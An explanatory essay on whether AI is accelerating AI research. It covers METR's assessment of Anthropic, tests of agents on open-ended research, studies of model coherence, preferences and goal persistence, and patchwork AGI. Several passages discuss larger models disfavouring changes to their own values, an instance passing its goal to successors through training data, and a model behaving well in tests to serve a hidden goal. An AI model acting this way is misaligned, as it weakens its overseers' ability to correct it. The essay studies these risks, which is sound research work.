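The model has terms for software, research effort and computing power, but none for an agent or a goal. Ten thousand instances that each finish a task and forget it count the same as one system with a ten-year plan if they do the same amount of useful research. A unified agent could still do that research better, for instance by losing less work in handovers. Anyone who thinks a fast takeoff needs such an agent has to show that other arrangements would do too little research or leave r too low.

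### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main outside evidence on whether this kind of feedback has begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

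Anthropic measures its models' capabilities with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice", but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

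When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. For example, if Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and the industry's best score by 14, a rise of 19 points in a year would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace but about 1.4 times the industry's.

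METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, though, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

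That 80 per cent figure bears most directly on recursive improvement and is also the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Outsiders can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they mostly have to rely on METR's account of the causes.

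METR's judgement does not appear biased towards Anthropic, however. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

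A doubled pace is not in itself a fast takeoff. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress, but if it doubles again each year, they will bring 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). One year of data cannot settle which path Anthropic is on, though scores from newer, unreleased models did make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

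The acceleration also came sooner than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Eth and Davidson's calculation starts at full automation, a stage Anthropic has not reached.

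### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's own figures on its use of AI are much larger than METR's estimate of its progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, from the same month, reports that Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also reports results from an internal test that asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

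According to Anthropic's October securities filing, Claude was writing over 90 per cent of the company's code by September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

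The amount of code written is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic says that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Between the second and third quarters, code per engineer rose from 8 to over 45 times the 2024 level, but METR's estimate for the whole year was a doubled pace. A model that makes one piece of training code run 52 times as fast also doesn't cut the total cost of training by a factor of 52. AlphaEvolve's modest effect on Gemini's total training time showed this on a smaller scale.

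METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line written now is as good as one written before 2025. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's estimate back to the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly like this:

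1. A model's abilities depend on both software and training compute. If each used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
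3. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. After months of acceleration, the gain in labour needed to keep going may be about tenfold.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the match is weak support because each step of her calculation contains a guess and people often misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

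If Cotra is roughly right, the limits that Eth and Davidson discuss are already having an effect. A tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress, partly because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. If so, the speed-up will fade unless AI's contribution keeps growing, because the number of human researchers cannot rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

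### Who sets the goals and who does the work

People still choose most of what Anthropic's AI works on. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more of them. An instance of Claude might write the code for a new training method in the morning and test it in the afternoon, and the researcher then decides whether the result justifies a larger, more expensive run. Anthropic says its engineers direct Claude and review the code it writes.

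METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of research judgement, notes that METR found no evidence that any of the four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. This was before Claude's share of research leadership had grown much. In the autumn, METR still found that AI could not, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life" that this might change soon.

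The published figures don't include the number of instances running, but it must be large if Claude writes nearly all the code. If a thousand employees each ran five instances at a time, for example, there would be 5,000. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

Each instance usually sees only a small part of the whole: its instructions, the files it opens, the results of its own commands, and any notes from people or other instances. In each research team in Kanke's experiment, for example, two instances of a model read a paper and proposed follow-up experiments, a third criticised the proposals, and a fourth chose five. The fourth had no tools, so it chose without having searched the literature or read the paper's code.

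This arrangement is closest to many instances of one model. It divides work much as Drexler's services do, but its parts are much less varied because Claude fills many of the roles. It is furthest from a single agent, since no instance holds the whole research plan in memory, and people hold most of the aims that last from month to month and record them in project documents. The company as a whole does pursue long-term goals, as companies did before they used AI.

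That could change as Claude leads more of the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. When projects run for months, Claude instances will have to keep track of long-term aims, even if each instance works for only a few hours before handing over to another. People could still set those aims, but would find it harder to notice if the projects drifted from them.

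### What agents could not do on open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could take over a whole research project. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data.

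Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and could start other instances to help. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The engineering went very well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

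The agents failed mainly in their judgement about the research. The persona agent planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to use a model's internal workings to detect changed data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would help. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's page limit.

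Both agents persisted through technical obstacles such as a crashing machine, but dropped their most ambitious research aims within ten hours. Soares's argument about long projects concerns systems that keep finding ways to reach a distant result, while these agents kept finding ways only to complete the smaller tasks along the way. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results.

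Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the cause was probably not one badly designed agent. But stronger models have since come out. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than improving measurable scores. If most of it depends on improving scores, agents could greatly speed up progress without learning to write a good paper.

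Later tests support different conclusions, partly because they measure different skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments on a fixed research problem. A model has twice the "experimental taste" of an expert if it reaches the same score with half as much computing for experiments run one after another. On this measure, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of sixteenfold a year, compared with every 14 months before that. This would make limited computing power less of a constraint, since a laboratory that chooses its experiments better needs fewer of them.

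Choosing what to investigate seems harder for the models. Kanke asked six of them to propose small experiments based on recent papers, then had all 415 proposals carried out. AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but the models were poor at telling which of their own proposals were best, and their top picks were not measurably better than the ones they had written first. Teams of instances cost more than single agents and gave no clear overall improvement. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), agents often picked the same research directions as human researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Where they departed from human research, their ideas tended to be weaker rather than good ones that humans had overlooked.

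METR found a similar weakness in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the models still did much better at coding than at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

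For now, human judgement remains an important part of the process. This may slow the feedback from one model to the next because, under Amdahl's law, any step that does not speed up limits how much the whole process can. Replacing that judgement would not necessarily require a unified agent, because an instance could become much better at choosing experiments without acquiring any goal that outlasts the project.

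### Naam's doubts about recursive improvement

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014) that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. He also noted that organisations of many people and computers already have abilities far beyond any individual's. Intel's engineers have long used the company's current chips to help design the next ones without causing an intelligence explosion.

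Naam's argument can be put in Eth and Davidson's terms. If the difficulty rises with the square of the software efficiency researchers want to reach, each doubling of efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort, and r is 0.5. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so if the first took six months, the tenth would take 256 years. Naam can therefore accept that AI will do all the research and still expect progress to slow down.

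Supporters of a fast takeoff can reply that this is an empirical claim about r. Eth and Davidson's evidence suggests that software research has been more productive than this, though their data leave plenty of room for doubt. The comparison with Intel is also weaker than it looks, because AI is taking over some of the engineers' own work at Anthropic, while better chips helped Intel's engineers but did not make them faster with each generation.

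METR's assessment does not refute Naam either. A large rise in research effort would speed up progress for a while even if r were 0.5, but the speedup would fade as ideas became harder to find. To tell a temporary speedup from lasting acceleration, outsiders would need to know how much research effort, human and automated, went into each improvement. Anthropic has that information, or could estimate it better than anyone else.

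Naam also joined the more recent dispute about whether Anthropic's progress is as fast as it seems. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analyzes the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, cites a recalculation by Naam when discussing whether the jump was as large as it appeared. Anthropic might have tuned its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to independent ones. The analysis also suggested that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case the faster pace might not last. METR later found that training compute did not explain the acceleration, which makes this less likely, but METR's figures still rely heavily on Anthropic's own version of the index.

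### What the "self" refers to

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, which is hard to answer for Anthropic. An instance of Claude that improves training code does not become more capable by doing so, and it may stop running when the task ends. The underlying model also stays the same while the instance works. The next model will benefit, but it is a separate product that people decide to train and may decide not to release. If anything here improves itself, it is the company as a whole, including its staff, chips and models.

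One reply is that progress would be just as fast whether a system rewrites itself or helps to build its replacement, because software efficiency rises in the same way in the growth model. Salvaggio's point therefore counts against the usual picture of self-improvement but gives little reason to expect slower progress.

Omohundro's argument about goal preservation requires only that an agent have a goal that extends beyond its current task, whether or not it thinks of its successor as itself. A Claude instance has no obvious reason to treat the next model as itself, but if it had such a goal, it could try to pass that goal on through the training data or code it writes.

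## Experiments on whether capable models act consistently

Experiments can partly test whether a model has goals that outlast its current task. A system with such a goal should keep making choices that serve it, so researchers have measured how consistently capable models behave. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that does something its developers did not want is steadily pursuing a wrong goal, as step 3 of the argument for misalignment assumes, or is a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

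The idea comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, who noticed that fears about misalignment assume a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent". People seem to be the most intelligent animals on the planet, yet their goals change and they often undermine their own plans.

### Splitting errors into two parts

Suppose researchers ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the right one. They can divide its error like this:

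error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around the typical one. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high has bias, while one that reads too high on Monday and too low on Tuesday has variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a bias error of 0.09 and a variance error of 0.01 has an error-incoherence of 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or 0.10, and mostly repeats one mistake. If the bias error is 0.02 and the variance error is 0.08, error-incoherence is 0.80 and the mistakes are mostly erratic. Total error is 0.10 in both cases, so the measure describes what kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many.

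In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA test) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

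The clearest result was that, across all the tasks and models, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the team compared the longer half of a model's attempts at each question with the shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer attempts were substantially more erratic. Telling models to reason for longer, however, improved their accuracy and made most of them slightly less erratic.

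Critics have offered another explanation for why answers vary more across long attempts than short ones. A question may have only one answer that a short argument can support but three that a long argument can. The variation would then come from the question and would be weak evidence about the model.

Size and intelligence had no consistent effect:

| Experiment | What happened to error-incoherence |
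|---|---|
| Qwen3 models on easy MMLU questions | It fell as the models got larger |
| Qwen3 models on the hardest MMLU questions | It stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise |
| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | It rose as the models got larger |
| Survey of people's opinions of animals, humans, organisations and AI models | People judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent |

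Unlike the other experiments, the survey measured how people think of entities such as a large company or a clever person. One group ranked the entities by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. A company with many departments may look incoherent because it has many goals, even if it pursues each of them well.

### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

An optimiser is a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of some measure. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably, or the other way round. They used the function

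f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which describes a valley with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the valley long and narrow, curving 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another.

A conventional program moved down the valley from many starting points in steps of equal length. The team then trained transformers of different sizes to predict each step, written as digits. They gave each model new starting points and had it follow its own predictions, so an early mistake affected every later step.

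Larger models got closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. All the models' errors became more erratic as the walk went on, though this levelled off in the smaller models once they lost the path and stopped making progress.

This is some evidence against the idea that training first produces a powerful optimiser and only later, if at all, gives it the right goal. But every training example headed for the bottom, so a small model that missed it lacked skill rather than having a different goal. The experiment could hardly have produced a capable optimiser with a wrong goal, which is what people worried about misalignment have in mind.

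In their blog post on the paper, Hägele and colleagues still draw the broad conclusion that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, accidents deserve more weight relative to misalignment than the dominance conclusion gives them.

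### What the measure leaves out

Many critics objected that wrong answers on a test are weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably has a gap in its knowledge. A broken model that answered "B" to everything would score as perfectly consistent in its errors, though it would have no goals. The team accepted this example and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They revised the blog post to make clear that they had measured the make-up of errors, not how consistent the models were when they succeeded.

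A model can have high error-incoherence and still rarely fail. Suppose a future model has a bias part of 0.000001 and a variance part of 0.001. Its error-incoherence is 0.999, close to the maximum, but it almost never fails. If someone gave it a harmful goal, it could pursue that goal very effectively. The team replied that the measure was meant to describe how a model fails when it does fail, and that an erratic failure is less dangerous because the next instance is unlikely to continue it. That reply answers the question they set out to study, but leaves open how well the model could pursue a goal, whether or not its developers intended that goal.

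A model could also behave well during tests because doing so served a hidden goal. The team answered that such a model would show up as biased, since it would consistently produce an outcome that nobody wanted. But it would do so only in tests where it saw a reason to act on the goal, and it would have little reason to on multiple-choice science questions.

Hägele and colleagues point out a more basic gap in their experiments. When developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will hit the wrong target more accurately, and they worry that this kind of bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink. They did not think their tasks had this problem to any meaningful degree, so the experiments mostly leave out one of the usual reasons for expecting unintended goals, the one behind the agent that put a bucket over its head.

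Software around a model can also remove much of the variance. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. For the erratic model described earlier, with a bias part of 0.02 and a variance part of 0.08, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.005 and the total error to 0.025. Error-incoherence drops from 0.80 to 0.20, so most of the remaining error is the same mistake each time.

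Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, because an agent cannot take back an email or restart a chemical plant. Mistakes are easier to discard in AI research, where a laboratory can have twenty instances of a model write the same piece of training code, test all the versions and keep the best, much as AlphaEvolve does. Erratic models could therefore still drive fast progress, and the system around them could be much more consistent than the models themselves.

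### A problem with the ratio

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the data and found a technical fault that bears on the results for larger models. They scored some invented answers with the original team's code. In each case, a model answers a three-option question nine times:

| How the nine answers fall | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
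| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each option, as if at random | 0.940 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than one that answers at random. This is because the formula gives a bias of zero when a model's most common answer is right, so every mistake counts as variance.

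Over a whole test, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets 20 questions wrong every time, which makes 200 wrong answers, and slips another 200 times on questions it usually gets right. Its ratio is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. On the same test, a larger model gets one question wrong every time and slips 40 times on the others, so its ratio is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The higher ratio makes the larger model look more erratic, although it slips only a fifth as often.

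Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. The largest model in each of three open families was more consistent than the smallest on all four measures. Hägele and colleagues had found similar results with two other formulas for bias and variance, but the ratios computed from those formulas also divide by the total error.

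This removes most of the support for the claim that larger language models are more erratic on hard questions. The result about longer reasoning holds up better. Accuracy falls on questions that take more reasoning, which should lower the ratio, but Hägele and colleagues found that it rose.

### Consistent preferences

A year before the hot mess paper, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They found that larger models have more consistent preferences, and that a single utility function describes those preferences better.

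They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and made each model choose, repeating the choices and swapping the order of the options. Then they fitted a model in which the utility of each event varies around an average μ with variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

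P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x averages one point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some choices correctly predict others.

Predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences, which make a money pump possible, appeared in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples for the largest. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

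Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist changes to their values.

Critics doubted that forced choices reveal values. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, which suggests that they do not care much about the content. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns it into a 50–50 preference. Averaging corrects for the order of the options, but a forced choice may still make a model look more opinionated than it is. Graham and colleagues report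 that when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

Two other studies that Graham and colleagues cite found the preferences fragile. When Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar improved an option by adding more of what had made it attractive, models that had preferred the original often failed to prefer the improved version. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. An agent with lasting goals should have more consistent preferences and values than these models showed.

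### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through their actions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model that always says it prefers one outcome may do nothing to bring that outcome about.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models. They first repeated the forced-choice method and got very consistent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, sometimes one near the top of the model's own ranking and sometimes one near the bottom. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which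 kind of outcome each was written for.

When the models worked for an outcome they favoured, the result beat their work for a disfavoured one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They could do better, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Offering to fund something generally harmful made their work worse.

This weakens the case for treating a consistent ranking as a set of goals. A person who cared ten times as much about one group's lives as another's would probably work harder to save the first group. But the experiment covers only the quality of written work, and Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused.

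### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues studied whether models have consistent preferences, while Hägele and colleagues studied how much of models' error is variance and how much is bias. An agent with consistent preferences can make either kind of error. A chess player who always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing may still blunder in a different place in every game, so that nearly all her errors are variance. Another player with the same preferences may fall into the same trap every time, so that his errors are mostly bias.

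Their methods also treat variation in a model's answers in opposite ways. If a model chooses the parrot over some other gift seven times out of ten, Mazeika and colleagues count it as preferring the parrot. One utility function can fit a thousand such majority preferences very well, even though three in ten of the individual answers contradict them. Hägele and colleagues measure the variation that this procedure averages out.

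Neither result establishes step 3, which requires goals that persist for months and shape what a system does. A preference for parrots may have no effect on behaviour, and a multiple-choice error is over in a moment. Other researchers have tried to measure goal pursuit more directly.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. Their score is

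(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres, careful use of the model's measuring skill would give 18, and the model builds one of 17. The model gained 2 of the 3 centimetres that its skill could have added, so its score is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

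Most of the models did not make a full effort. They measured each block several times when that was the whole task, but fewer times when it was part of a larger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of a model. But the test covers only goals given in the prompt, so it cannot detect a goal that a model picked up in training.

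Arghal and colleagues tested a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, in simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when it had two equally short routes, one with a key that opened nothing, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of attempts. An agent efficiently pursuing the goal would have no reason to favour that route. The model seems to have learned to collect keys even when they are useless.

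Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or the system is uncertain. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze and traces of plans several steps long.

Graham and colleagues tested consistency on 175 questions, such as what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. They chose questions for which a contradiction could not easily be blamed on ambiguity or indifference, and asked each one 20 times. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, gave an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Developers train models on questions much like these, so the result may reflect thorough training more than settled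 values.

Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were far less consistent. One trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Researchers use such models to study what a misaligned AI would be like, but these are poor examples of the steady agent in step 3. Mixing ordinary data into the training of two politically slanted models restored their consistency, so the incoherence probably comes from narrow training and may not affect every misaligned model.

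### Keeping a goal over time

Step 3 depends most on whether a model sticks to a goal through a long task. In *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of this question, all the agents tended to drift from their goal when they had to adapt over long periods under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated a stock-trading simulation from that study with newer models. Each agent had instructions to maximise profit, but received news reports and messages from its colleagues that pressed it to invest in low-emission companies instead.

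Over 30 rounds of trading, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift. This is the best evidence here that models are getting better at keeping to a goal over a long task, and it fits Soares's argument that useful work on long projects requires persistence. However, the models were given the goal in their instructions, and 30 rounds of trading is a much shorter task than a year of research.

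The newer models' persistence was also easy to disrupt. When Menon and colleagues had them take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Others recognised the right goal but failed to pursue it fully, for example by putting new money into profitable companies while keeping the old low-emission shares. In a separate test, the team changed an agent's instructions halfway through from pursuing profit to pursuing low emissions, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit.

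Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inheriting drift from earlier work across the trading tests. For most of the other models, the record of that work could outweigh the instructions. In automated research, where one instance often picks up another's unfinished project, a mistaken aim could therefore persist in the shared record even if no single model had a lasting goal.

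## General intelligence assembled from many agents

A group of AI agents can have an aim in its shared record that no single member has, and it might also have abilities that no member has. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by a team at Google DeepMind, describes a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a network of agents that together can do any task people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. The idea builds on Drexler's AI services. The team thinks AGI may first appear in this form, possibly without anyone planning it.

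### How the parts would combine

The team's example is a financial report that is too much for any one agent:

1. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

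The agents may be less different than they look, because much of the difference can come from scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and routines. B and D could be instances of one model, B with a search engine and D with a programming environment.

Agents in such a network need to find each other and exchange work, and common standards make this easier. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents pass tasks to one another. The team thinks the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

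Transaction costs, the costs of arranging and checking each exchange, also have to be low. Suppose the report costs $5 from a leading general model and $2 from the four specialists combined, before transaction costs. With four handovers at $1 each, the specialists' total comes to $6, so the customer uses the general model. If a new standard cuts the cost of a handover to 10 cents, the total falls to $2.40 and the customer switches to the specialists.

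Many tasks could pass this point at about the same time, so the team thinks a patchwork might arrive suddenly. A better orchestrator, a program that divides tasks and assigns them to agents, could have the same effect. Electricity and computers spread much more slowly because firms had to reorganise before they saw much benefit. The team expects a similar delay if agents remain awkward to install.

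A patchwork would also be hard to notice because there would be no single new model to test. The team suggests watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information.

The financial report example is already dated, because one general agent can now search, read filings and run code. The team also argues that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so customers will keep using cheaper specialized agents. That is plausible for ordinary work, but a fast takeoff depends on the hardest work, where a laboratory will pay for the best model.

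Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that specialists can also be more capable. They compare one model that learns everything with K specialists and a router that sends each task to the right one. In their analysis, the single model's error shrinks with the number of training examples N roughly as N^(−1/D), where D measures the complexity of the whole range of tasks. Each specialist learns a simpler problem, of complexity d, but from only N/K examples. With ten million examples, ten specialists, D = 14 and d = 3, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the specialists' errors add up to 0.10.

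The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the router hardly ever makes a mistake and that the single model learns without exploiting any structure in its tasks. Real language models do exploit structure, since what they learn from one kind of text helps with others. This is largely how they displaced the specialised systems that Drexler expected.

### Markets and centrally run collectives

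*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes two ways a group of human-level agents might become superintelligent, meaning more capable than large human organisations. One is a market, in which agents buy and sell services, prices show where there is demand, and the whole economy solves problems that no participant understands. The other is a centrally directed collective, such as a fully automated company.

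Central direction might work better for AIs than for people. If a human manager can supervise ten others, an organisation of a million needs about six levels of management, and information gets lost at each level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. The employees could also be instances of one model, which would make conflicting aims less likely.

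But a coordinator still has to make sense of what the agents report. If 10,000 agents each send a 500-word summary, the coordinator receives five million words. It can read them quickly, but combining them into one plan is harder, and a summary may omit the detail that matters. A market avoids this problem because buyers need to know only the price and quality of what they buy. Markets work well for a standard service such as translation, but much less well for a research project in which each result changes what everyone else should do.

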